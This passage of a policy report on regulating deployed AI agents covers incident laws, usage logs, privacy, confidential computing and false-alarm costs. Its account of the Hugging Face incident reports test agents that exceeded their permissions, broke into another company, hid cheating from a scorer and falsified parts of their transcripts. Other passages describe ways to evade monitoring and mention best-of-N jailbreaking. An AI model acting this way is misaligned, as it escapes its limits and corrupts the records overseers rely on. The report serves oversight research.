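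An operator could defeat the system by leaving the label off, changing it every day or giving the same one to a hundred agents. Signatures could make a forged label detectable, but they can't force anyone to use a label. Work that one agent passes to another is also harder to follow. *Beyond Training* considered but left out a mechanism for verifying such chains of delegation, because Ansari found at most one academic source for it and no commercial product.

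### Reports the law already requires

The EU, California and New York require incident reports after something has gone wrong. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

In California, a "critical safety incident" can be any of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
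- A catastrophic risk causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's law uses nearly the same definitions.

None of these duties applies specifically to deploying agents. The shop agent could run for years without appearing in any report, as long as it caused no serious harm. California's reports on risks from internal use come closest to covering deployment because they can include agents that a developer runs itself, but the law requires a risk assessment rather than a list of agents and their permissions. Goemans and colleagues note that the European code of practice also requires monitoring after a model's release, which gives providers a reason to collect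 some of this data.

### What the logs showed in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had developed the models and ran both the agents and the machines they worked on, so it had far better access to the agents' records than a provider has to those of a customer's agent. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

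| Date | What the records showed | Who saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an unauthorized message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal OpenAI team | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the board |
| 27 June | Unusual network activity, which responders traced to a hacking test and a message board | On-call staff | They advised that the test need not stop |
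| 5 July | Signs of a break-in at an internal OpenAI service | Incident responders | They took the service offline and made repairs; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | An intrusion at Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July | Hugging Face, which told the public | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI's security staff | They began to stop the tests |
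| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Both companies | They connected the two investigations, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July |

OpenAI employees had therefore seen parts of the evidence three times before the attack on Hugging Face began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. Better logging alone would probably not have fixed this, because the June responders already knew about the message board. That information needed to reach somebody who understood its importance and had the authority to keep the tests stopped.

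Hugging Face had good records too. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 events but could not tell which model was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face went to law enforcement without knowing who was behind the attack. Hugging Face might have found out sooner if OpenAI's network had automatically attached an agent identifier to outgoing traffic. OpenAI could hardly have relied on the agents to attach it themselves.

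Outside researchers learned much more from the full text. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by a researcher from Redwood Research and two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test's scoring software worked. The researchers could not have learned this motive from token counts and lists of tools.

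The transcripts were not entirely reliable, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. The researchers also missed a small fraction of the relevant activity and left much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes.

A usage report based on OpenAI's settings would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access, so it could have reported honestly and still been wrong about what they were doing. A report on agents should compare the permissions an operator granted with the actions its systems recorded. OpenAI later ran the automatic review system it uses for customers on a set of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged many dangerous actions. OpenAI had not used that system in the test, so a reporting rule limited to customers would have missed these agents.

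It is debatable whether the incident met California's definition of a critical safety incident. The accounts mention no deaths or injuries, so the main provision that could apply is the one on deception. The agents worked to get around controls and hide their cheating from the scorer, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A rule requiring reports when agents exceed their permissions would have covered the incident much more clearly.

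### Twenty ways to govern a running model

Usage records are part of a larger set of tools. *Beyond Training* rates twenty mechanisms that act when a model runs. Six monitor its use, seven help to verify records or claims about it, and seven restrict what the model or its user can do. For fifteen of the twenty, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology. These fifteen include token counts, account records, limits on tools and ways to suspend a customer. A regulator might not be able to rely on all fifteen against someone who wanted to defeat them.

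Ansari therefore also rated each mechanism against four kinds of adversary, each at three levels of capability. Thirteen of the twenty were adequate against a user with little capability, but only three were adequate against a highly capable user, such as an intelligence service. The deployer is the company or government that operates the AI system. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable, state-level deployer, though three offered partial protection: isolated hardware that can prove what it ran, signatures on tool calls, and limits on the rate of requests. All six monitoring mechanisms were inadequate. Such a deployer can run the model on its own machines, outside any provider's records.

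These ratings are mostly one person's judgement, based on what four companies say about their own products. A second rater independently scored the readiness of seven mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously. Agreement was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but it falls to 0.53 with a simpler method that ignores how far apart the ratings are. The second rater did not score how well the mechanisms hold up against adversaries. Even so, the result for state-level deployers is easy to believe, because anyone who controls the machines and the software can usually control the logs as well.

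### Checking a provider's report

Providers, like states, can report dishonestly. A provider earns money from agents, and reporting a dangerous one could bring an investigation or lose it a customer. Even voluntary investigations create awkward incentives. In one, OpenAI chose the dates that outside researchers would examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report states otherwise. But METR also says that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. The Decoder reports that METR has since called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the serious ones or review the company's investigation.

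An auditor could test a provider directly. They could open ordinary accounts, run agents with known goals and permissions, and look for those agents in the next report. If the provider left out one agent in ten at random, 20 test agents would reveal an omission with probability

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The test would fail if the provider recognized the auditor's accounts and took care to report them accurately. The auditor could also compare reported token totals with customers' bills. This would make heavy use harder to hide, but one shop agent's $100 would be easy to miss.

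Honest providers can produce very different reports if they choose their own definitions. For its study, Anthropic defined an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Read broadly, that definition could cover the translation service if it had a tool to look up words in a glossary. Another provider might count only systems that run for a day without human input, and report far fewer agents. A regulator would need to set one definition and give every provider the same labelled examples to classify, so that it could compare their error rates.

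Averages also hide rare cases. Anthropic left out groups of actions that too few customers had performed, so an agent unlike any other would not have appeared in its results. That is reasonable in a public study, but a regulator looking for unusual agents would need the individual entries. To complete those entries accurately, a provider would have to examine instructions and tool calls that its customers may consider confidential.

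## Data retention, confidentiality and privacy

Monitoring how people use a model exposes much more information than monitoring how a developer trained it. A regulator can check the compute used in a training run without seeing any of the data, but a record of inference contains what people typed into the model and what it answered. *Beyond Training* makes this point, citing work by Bernabei and colleagues on the privacy hurdles that compute governance already faces.

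An agent's record is usually more revealing than a service's. The translation company's prompts contain its customers' contracts, which may be sensitive. The shop agent's prompts contain emails from shoppers and wholesalers who have no agreement with the model provider, along with supplier prices and perhaps the password to a payment account. A programming agent reads source code and the keys that developers leave in configuration files. Each request repeats the recent history, and the shop agent averages 12,500 tokens a request, so a single logged request could show more than 8,000 words of past business.

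### Four levels of monitoring

How much monitoring exposes depends largely on what the provider stores:

| Level | What the provider stores | What it could show about the shop agent | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account data | Company, owners, contact person, declared use | Who is responsible, and whether the company admits to running an agent | The company's identity and some of its plans |
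| Usage counts | Time, tokens, cache reads and region of each request | A chain of requests that has lasted for months | Working hours, volume of business, clues to the task |
| Automated flags | A label that software assigns after reading the text | Anything the software looks for, such as access to payments | Little if the label is right, unfair suspicion if it is wrong |
| Full content | Prompts, outputs and tool calls | The goal, the tools and the attempted actions | Emails, prices, source code, passwords |

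Readings from the chips expose even less than account data, but they can't tell one customer from another on a shared server.

A provider's usage counts could probably reveal a good deal about a customer's business. AgentPrint could often identify an agent from encrypted traffic alone, and a provider's counts are more orderly than anything an eavesdropper collects.

Automated flagging requires software to scan all of a customer's text, even if the provider stores almost none of it. The customer has to trust that the provider deletes the text afterwards and scans only for what it says it does.

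Recognizing an agent requires much less content than investigating one. The operator's instructions and the list of tools normally come with every request, so one request is often enough to identify the agent's stated goal and tools. The counts show how long the agent has been running. The researchers who studied the Hugging Face break-in, however, needed the full transcripts to work out why the agents had done it. A register of agents could therefore rely mostly on the first three levels, with full content available to investigators after an incident. The main exception is an agent with a general tool for running commands, because its permissions are clear only from the commands it writes.

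### What providers keep

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep some prompts for a limited time to look for misuse. Some businesses that handle medical records or legal papers can't accept this and ask for zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store prompts and outputs after serving them. The developer documentation of OpenAI and Google and a help page, Anthropic's *Covered Models*, gave these terms in November 2026:

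| Models | What the provider keeps by default | For how long | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, through its own API | Monitoring logs that may contain prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Approved customers can have their content left out |
| Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | All prompts and outputs | At least 30 days | Temporary zero retention for some companies that use Fable internally |
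| Most of Google's | Prompts that software flags as suspicious, if Google decides to log them | Up to 90 days | Customers with a negotiated master agreement |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and responses, inside the customer's environment | Up to 30 days | No human review for customers with a master agreement |
| Mythos, Fable and OpenAI's newer models, through Google's cloud | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Zero retention if the model's developer approves |

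OpenAI's default retention period hasn't changed since Ansari saved the providers' pages in May. At that time, Google had a 60-day tier for the most capable models from other developers, and an early copy of the contract for that tier, Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, also allowed 60 days. Google's documentation now gives 30 days.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required customers with zero retention to give it up to use its strongest models, the Mythos class, unless it grants them the temporary exception. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in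 certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each time they do.

OpenAI still offers zero retention for its newest models but reserves the right to withdraw it for particular models and customers. If it does, it can either keep all of the customer's content in encrypted form without human review, or keep and read only the content its software flags.

Zero retention does not suit agents that rely on the provider to store their memory. OpenAI's API has an endpoint for agents (an endpoint is an address that accepts one type of request) that stores the agent's data until the customer deletes it and is not eligible for zero retention. An operator that wants zero retention has to use a different endpoint and keep the agent's notes on its own machines. This protects the operator's secrets, but the provider loses access to some of the best evidence about the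 agent.

Deletion after 30 days would also make usage reports harder to check. The provider would have to fill in each entry before deleting the text behind it. By the time an auditor received a six-month report on the shop agent, only about the last month of entries could still be compared with the original requests.

### When a court overrides deletion

All three companies' terms make exceptions for legal demands. For example, The New York Times and other newspapers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement over its use of their articles, and they wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. She asked instead whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete.

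By May 2025, OpenAI had not said that it would preserve the output logs it would otherwise delete. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then ordered it to preserve and segregate all of them, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI said at the time that API customers with zero retention were unaffected because it stored none of their content.

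The two sides agreed to end the arrangement after four and a half months. Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), the general duty stopped on 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 listed websites, wherever the requests came from.

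People outside OpenAI then got to see some of ChatGPT's logs. In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, according to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026). He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but thought the limited sample, the removal of personal details and a court order restricting use of the material protected them well enough. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs two months later. The newspapers have also accused OpenAI of deleting logs and asked for sanctions, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, according to *OpenAI quotes 20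 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

If a government required providers to store prompts in order to find agents, litigants with no interest in AI safety could ask for them too. Removing names would probably protect an agent's operator less than it protects someone chatting about a recipe, because a company's emails and source code can identify it even without names. The strictest view comes from the makers of OpenPCC, a privacy standard, who write in an article for the Cloud Security Alliance that a provider can rule out a subpoena for prompts only by never storing them.

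### The legal tests

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any prompt or output that contains personal data. Three of its principles affect agent monitoring. Under *purpose limitation*, a company that collects personal data for one purpose can't reuse it for an incompatible one. Google promises to use its logs of other developers' advanced models only to monitor abuse, so a regulator who wanted the same logs for a register of agents would probably need a new law. *Data minimisation* limits the company to data that is necessary for the purpose. If a single request shows an agent's goal and tools, the company would find it hard to justify keeping months of email to find them. *Storage limitation* requires the company to delete or anonymise the data once the purpose no longer requires it.

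The GDPR also distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles it on the controller's instructions. A business customer is usually the controller, and the model provider is its processor. Google's addendum follows this arrangement by treating the customer's acceptance as an instruction to store and review the prompts. A legal duty to report on agents would give the provider a separate basis for using the data, but the duty would have to be proportionate to its aim.

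The EU Court of Justice has been strict about proportionality when governments make phone and internet companies keep records of everyone. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive that required these companies to store communications metadata for six months to two years. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it ruled out general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data, even for fighting serious crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed states to order general retention for a limited time when they face a serious threat to national security, and targeted retention to fight serious crime. It also allowed them to make companies keep basic identity data about all their users.

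Those cases were about metadata. The Court went further for content in *Schrems* (2015), which held that a law giving public authorities generalized access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy. The rulings apply to AI providers only by analogy, but they fit the four levels fairly well. A duty to keep account data for every customer looks defensible. A duty to keep detailed usage records for everyone would be doubtful, and a duty to store every prompt for the government would probably be struck down. A duty to keep more data on customers who have declared a high-risk agent would be easier to defend, because it is targeted.

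American constitutional law puts more weight on who holds the record. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that it doesn't protect bank records or dialled phone numbers, because customers had voluntarily given them to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to extend that rule to a long history of phone locations, because such a history reveals too much about a person's life. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court had already protected the text of emails stored with a provider.

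Prompts are more like email than dialled numbers, so investigators would probably need a warrant to take their full text. Account data and usage counts seem easier to obtain. Judge Stein's ruling partly resembles the older cases, since he stressed that ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. However, he was ruling on evidence in a civil lawsuit, not on a government search.

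In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld banks' basic duties to keep records and report large cash transactions, which suggests that AI providers could be required to keep similar records and report regularly. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they complied. An American reporting law would be legally safer if it let providers challenge a request for additional records before complying.

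### Summaries and flags

Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, summarizes how people use a model without showing analysts any individual conversation. It works in five steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short summary of it, with instructions to leave out names and other private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. A model gives each group a title and description, again without private details.
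4. Software removes groups with too few accounts or conversations.
5. A model checks the remaining descriptions for private information before analysts see them.

In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A regulator could use such a system to learn that agents running shops are becoming common, but not which companies run them, and the fourth step would filter out a very unusual agent altogether. These omissions are intended to protect privacy, but a register of agents would need the information they remove.

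Keeping content only after a flag preserves individual cases. Google's ordinary system scans prompts and may log suspicious ones for its employees to read. OpenAI and Anthropic have designed newer systems that search for patterns over time without giving their own staff the text. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its version, Private Safety Processing, works like this:

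1. The customer's content goes into storage that the customer controls, or into OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls.
2. Automated software examines related interactions together.
3. If it finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, while the customer receives the full alert.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act. The customer can share the text if it wants to appeal.

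Anthropic announced a similar system on 1 September, two weeks after OpenAI's preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the company worked on it with more than 100 customers, including every American bank classed as globally systemically important. The monitoring data can stay in the customer's cloud account, and Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of it for signs of serious misuse.

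One of those signs is a stolen or leaked password, which a thief could use to run an agent at the customer's expense. So although monitoring content can expose a customer's secrets, it can also help protect them.

Neither announcement gives an error rate for the flags. Both systems look mainly for misuse, and running an agent isn't misuse. Their closest equivalent to an alert about agents is OpenAI's example of a system that keeps acting after being told to stop. But software that reads all the text could also assign labels such as "can spend money without approval" or "has no end date", and report only those. This would give a regulator most of what it needs to recognize an agent without sending it the emails and passwords.

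Who received the labels would also matter a lot. Anthropic's system sends flags directly to the customer, whose own staff deal with them. That suits a bank worried about a thief or a careless employee. But if the shop company itself had set up a dangerous agent, the warning would go to that same company. A regulator would need at least the alert's category and the account it belonged to, which OpenAI receives under its system.

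### Confidential computing

With any of these systems, the customer has to trust the provider's software to send back only what the provider promised. Confidential computing could let the customer check. A typical exchange would go as follows:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip.
2. When the chip starts a protected session, it calculates a fingerprint of the software in that session and signs it with a key derived from the secret one. This is *attestation*.
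3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program the customer or an auditor has inspected.
4. If they match, the customer sends encrypted data that only the protected session can decrypt.
5. The program runs the model and releases only the outputs that its code allows.

Confidential computing slows AI models only slightly. In tests published in 2024 by engineers at Phala Network, a confidential-computing company, it slowed most typical requests on an H100 GPU by less than 7%. Large models with long inputs, which agents often use, lost almost no speed. Most of the delay came from moving encrypted data between the CPU and the GPU.

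Whether a private session hides an agent from a regulator depends on the program it runs. If the session only runs the model, nobody outside it can see the goal or the list of tools. OpenPCC also anonymizes customers to stop timing and payment records from identifying them, which would remove much of the evidence in the account data and usage counts too. But if the program also labels agents and sends the labels to the regulator, the customer can verify that only the labels leave the session, and the regulator can verify that the provider ran the agreed labelling software.

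*Beyond Training* estimates that attested inference is two to three years from practical use. In May 2026 Nvidia offered confidential computing on its H100 and B200 chips, but none of the four providers in the survey made it available through its model API. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on such systems, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved practical problems. Every update changes the software's fingerprint, so somebody has to inspect the new version before customers can rely on it.

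### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust the chip. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. After a request, it generates a proof that this model produced this output from the input. A *zero-knowledge* proof shows this without revealing the weights, and some systems also hide the input. Anyone with the proof can check it much faster than the provider can generate it.

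Generating the proof is the slow part. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that it took just under 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model, though the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. By comparison, an A100 can process a 2,000-token prompt with a model of that size in less than a second. *Beyond Training* found no provider that offered such proofs and lists them among the mechanisms that need roughly five to ten more years of research.

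The basic proof would help a customer who suspects that the provider has substituted a cheaper model. It wouldn't identify an agent, because it doesn't depend on what the output is for. To identify agents, the provider would have to run a labelling program on the hidden text and prove the result. If that program is a 13-billion-parameter model and each 15-minute proof covers 2,000 tokens, the shop agent's 25 million tokens would need 12,500 proofs, or about 130 days of computing on one chip. Checking only a few requests would take far less computing and might be enough, since each one normally contains the instructions and tools.

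Proofs and attestation can show that a program processed the data correctly, but not that the provider submitted all of the data. A dishonest provider could run the labelling software on every account except the one it wanted to hide. An auditor would still need test accounts to catch this.

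## The burden on lawful users

If hardly any of a provider's customers are doing what a regulator is looking for, most of the accounts a detector flags will belong to lawful users, even if the detector is very accurate and the provider runs it honestly on every account.

### False alarms

Suppose a government prohibits certain kinds of agent, and a provider with one million accounts has to find them. 100 of the accounts run a prohibited agent. The detector catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the rest:

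true alarms = 0.99 × 100 = 99

false alarms = 0.03 × 999,900 ≈ 30,000

Only about one alarm in 300 is correct. These rates are illustrative. The 3% is close to the 3.06% that Rahman and Tajdari measured, but their detector was for training, and a detector for prohibited agents could do much better or worse.

If a reviewer spends half an hour on each alarm, one round of checks takes about 15,000 hours, or a year's work for about eight people. If the provider repeats the check every month and the errors are independent, about 31% of lawful customers will be falsely flagged at least once within a year. In practice, the same customers would probably trigger false alarms repeatedly, because something about their normal work resembles what the software is designed to detect.

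A second check can remove many of these errors. Goemans and colleagues suggest that cloud companies combine two signals. If a classifier flags the content and the customer's inference compute also jumps, the company might have grounds to inspect specific logs, unless a verified customer's legitimate purpose explains the activity.

Suppose the second check confirms 90% of the prohibited agents that reach it and wrongly flags 3% of the lawful customers as prohibited. Or suppose the provider runs the first detector only on accounts whose agents run for more than a day and can spend money or execute any command, and that these 10,000 accounts include 90 of the 100 prohibited agents.

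| Method | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Prohibited agents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check on every account | 99 | 29,997 | 0.3% | 1 |
| Two independent checks | 89 | 900 | 9% | 11 |
| Two checks, the second repeating half of the first one's false alarms | 89 | 14,999 | 0.6% | 11 |
| One check on the 10,000 accounts | 89 | 297 | 23% | 11 |
| Two independent checks on the 10,000 accounts | 80 | 9 | 90% | 20 |

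The third row may be more realistic than the second. A company hired to test clients' security by breaking into their systems sends text that looks like an attack, and its compute use probably jumps too, so both checks would flag it. Narrowing the population is more reliable, but it only works if the provider knows which accounts belong in the smaller group. I assumed that 90 of the 100 prohibited agents are in that group, which is generous because their operators have a reason to stay out of it.

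All of the later methods also miss more agents. Whether a government can accept 20 missed agents depends on how much damage one of them could do. The burden on lawful users depends largely on how the provider responds to an alarm. If it asks the customer a question first, 30,000 false alarms are a nuisance, but if it suspends accounts immediately, 30,000 customers lose their service.

### What banks report and who reads it

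American banks have faced a similar problem for about fifty years. The Bank Secrecy Act requires them to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) about cash transactions above $10,000 in a day and transactions that look suspicious. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to access only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The $10,000 reporting threshold dates from 1972. Adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 in 2023 and cut the number of reports by at least 90%.

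But the small reports are often the useful ones. The median amount in the cash reports that IRS criminal investigators used was about $12,000 (IRS, 2026), so the higher threshold would have removed most of them. A report can also be useful without starting a case. Only 11.7% of these investigations began with a bank filing, but almost 89% had a filing about the main subject. At the FBI, the share of active investigations linked to reports ranged from 15.1% for international terrorism to 47.6% for organized drug crime, though a link doesn't show that the report helped.

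The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has published a much harsher assessment. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, argues that if reports mostly help after investigators have noticed a crime, the investigators could get the same records with a warrant. The 275 is his own estimate and covers only the tax agency's investigations, so comparing it with every report filed is unfair. But his point about timing is good, and it suggests that AI providers could keep most records themselves until an investigator has a reason to ask for them. An agent may still do its damage before anyone has a reason to ask.

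The argument is hard to settle because, as GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) points out, law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are. FinCEN therefore can't tell banks which reports are worth filing.

FIU-the Netherlands screens banks' reports before they reach the police. According to its *Annual report 2025* (2026), it analyses reports of "unusual" transactions and passes on only those it declares suspicious. Its *Annual review 2024* gives almost 3.5 million reports and 118,408 suspicious transactions for that year, or about 3%. A year earlier, there were just over 2 million reports and 180,578 suspicious transactions, so a large increase in reporting did not produce more leads. The German agency also passed on fewer reports in 2025, down 24% to 67,024, while incoming volumes rose. It attributes the fall to a sharper focus on high-risk cases, according to PayTechLaw's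 *FIU Annual Report 2025*.

### Costs and de-risking

GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) estimated that the direct cost of compliance at 11 banks in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. The three smallest banks each spent about 2% of their operating expenses on compliance, while the three largest each spent less than 1%. Verifying customers' identities made up 29% of the cost on average, and reporting 28%. GAO warns that these results don't generalize to other banks.

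These figures leave out the burden on customers whom banks turn away. A bank can refuse a whole class of customers, without suspecting anyone in particular, if checking them costs more than they bring in. This is called de-risking. The banks in GAO's sample had also limited higher-risk activities to manage their costs.

Cannabis businesses are an extreme case. American Banker's *Compliance burden key barrier to cannabis banking, GAO finds* reports that only about 11% of insured banks and credit unions filed suspicious-activity reports on such businesses in 2024, and some of those may have handled only occasional transactions. Owners and managers said they and their employees had trouble getting personal financial services because of where they worked. Cannabis is still illegal under federal law, so compliance costs are only part of the explanation.

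If the law punishes a model provider for missing a prohibited agent but not for refusing a lawful one, the provider's cheapest policy may be to refuse every agent that trades cryptocurrency or tests computer security.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

US banks must report cash deposits above $10,000 to help detect money laundering. That rule targets a crime and relies on an amount that banks can measure exactly, whereas running an AI agent is normally lawful and no single number could serve as a similar threshold. A false alarm about an AI customer can also expose far more about them, since a prompt reveals more than a record of one payment.

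The volume is different too. *Beyond Training* observes that customer checks on inference must handle huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. The shop agent alone sent 2,000. Having an employee review each request, as banks do with suspicious payments, would cost more than the service, so nearly all the checks would have to be automated. GAO's figures are therefore a poor guide to the total cost for AI providers, although small companies would probably still pay proportionally more.

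Reports about AI agents also need to be read quickly. A record of laundered money can still be good evidence years later, but a report that an agent is breaking into computers does little good while it sits unread. A customer whom every bank refuses has few alternatives, but one whom every model provider refuses may be able to download an open-weight model. Exclusion therefore does less harm to lawful users, and the checks are less effective against everyone else.

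### Who would pay

**Small developers** have to fill in the same forms as large ones, with fewer staff. In the sample usage report, the shop agent's model cost $100 for six months. If its declarations took ten hours at $50 an hour, they would cost $500, five times as much as the model. Goemans and colleagues warn that licensing or entry requirements may favour established companies over new competitors.

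Researchers often do things that look like misuse. Someone testing a model's safeguards may send the same harmful prompts that an attacker would. A university may be able to explain this to a provider, but an independent researcher is less likely to get a quick answer.

**People without accepted identity documents** could fail a check before anyone considered what they wanted to do. They include some refugees, and people with valid documents from a country the provider doesn't support. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring some organizations to verify their identity with a government-issued document from a supported country before using certain advanced models through its API. Public figures on how many lawful applicants such checks turn away are hard to find, so it is difficult to judge how serious the problem is.

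People with a reason to stay anonymous may have valid identity documents. A journalist may want an agent to sort through leaked files, or an opposition group may want one to monitor its government's announcements. A record that identifies them would put them at risk, since someone could steal it or demand it in court.

Foreign customers have a related worry about privacy and trade secrets. The 2024 American proposal on foreign cloud customers would have required their names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and IP addresses. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes how French AI experts warned their president that such rules threatened both.

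### The case for tiers

Supporters of checks can reply that most of this burden comes from applying them to everyone. With invented numbers for the million accounts, a rule that kept the expensive checks for a few of them might look like this:

| Use | Accounts | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| No outside actions without a person's approval, such as translation | 900,000 | One question when the account opens |
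| A bounded agent with limited permissions, such as one that repairs programs inside a closed test environment | 90,000 | Declared purpose and permissions |
| An agent that runs for more than a day and can spend money or execute any command, such as the shop agent | 10,000 | Verified responsible person, a test of the off switch, regular usage reports |

If a full check costs $200, checking the top tier costs $2 million, while checking all accounts costs $200 million. The journalist and the refugee could still use a model for most purposes without showing a document. For the top tier, a university, employer or press association could vouch for a user without giving the provider their name, as long as somebody can reach that user and stop the agent.

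This case seems strong, and the bank figures mostly support it. Goemans and colleagues likewise think it may be neither feasible nor useful to put frontier-safety duties on the many systems that don't advance what AI can do. Financial regulators are moving the same way. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed that banks run more risk-based programmes, which would shift resources from low-risk customers to higher-risk ones. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) says this could reduce the burden in theory, but existing guidance already calls for risk-based programmes. Tiers may therefore change little unless regulators also stop penalizing companies for isolated mistakes. The proposal partly addresses this by reserving significant enforcement for systemic or serious failures to carry out a programme.

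Exemptions can also be too broad. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted about 99% of the companies that had been required to report their real owners, including all American ones. Yet GAO concluded that American shell companies can pose significant risks of illicit finance, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). GAO also found that agencies' searches of the ownership data fell sharply in October 2024, five months before the exemption, and generally stayed low until March 2026. FinCEN cites the exemption as one reason for the low use, along with lawsuits and changes to the programme. An exemption for AI users should depend on what the system is allowed to do, since a small domestic company can run a very dangerous agent.

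Operators can also try to get into a lower tier, for example by restarting an agent every 23 hours and letting it continue from its notes. A provider would have to treat these runs as one, and there would be disputes about which runs to combine. Banks similarly have to add up a customer's cash transactions for the day to catch split deposits, and some of the banks and other filers GAO interviewed found even that rule unclear.

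### How to tell whether tiers work

If an auditor examined 3,000 randomly chosen low-tier accounts and found no agent that belonged in a higher tier, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of the accounts in that tier were misplaced. Among 900,000 accounts, up to about 900 could still be misplaced. Random samples can show whether the tiers sort customers roughly correctly, but they can't rule out ten prohibited agents. Finding those would require test accounts that pose as low-tier customers.

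Providers and investigators would also have to record from the start what happened to each alarm, which American law enforcement mostly failed to do with bank reports. The useful figures are the share of alarms that were right, the share of reports that investigators opened, and how long wrongly suspended customers waited to get their accounts back. If investigators opened only one report in twenty, the government should check, as with the $12,000 cash reports, that a narrower trigger would still produce the reports they used, and then narrow it.

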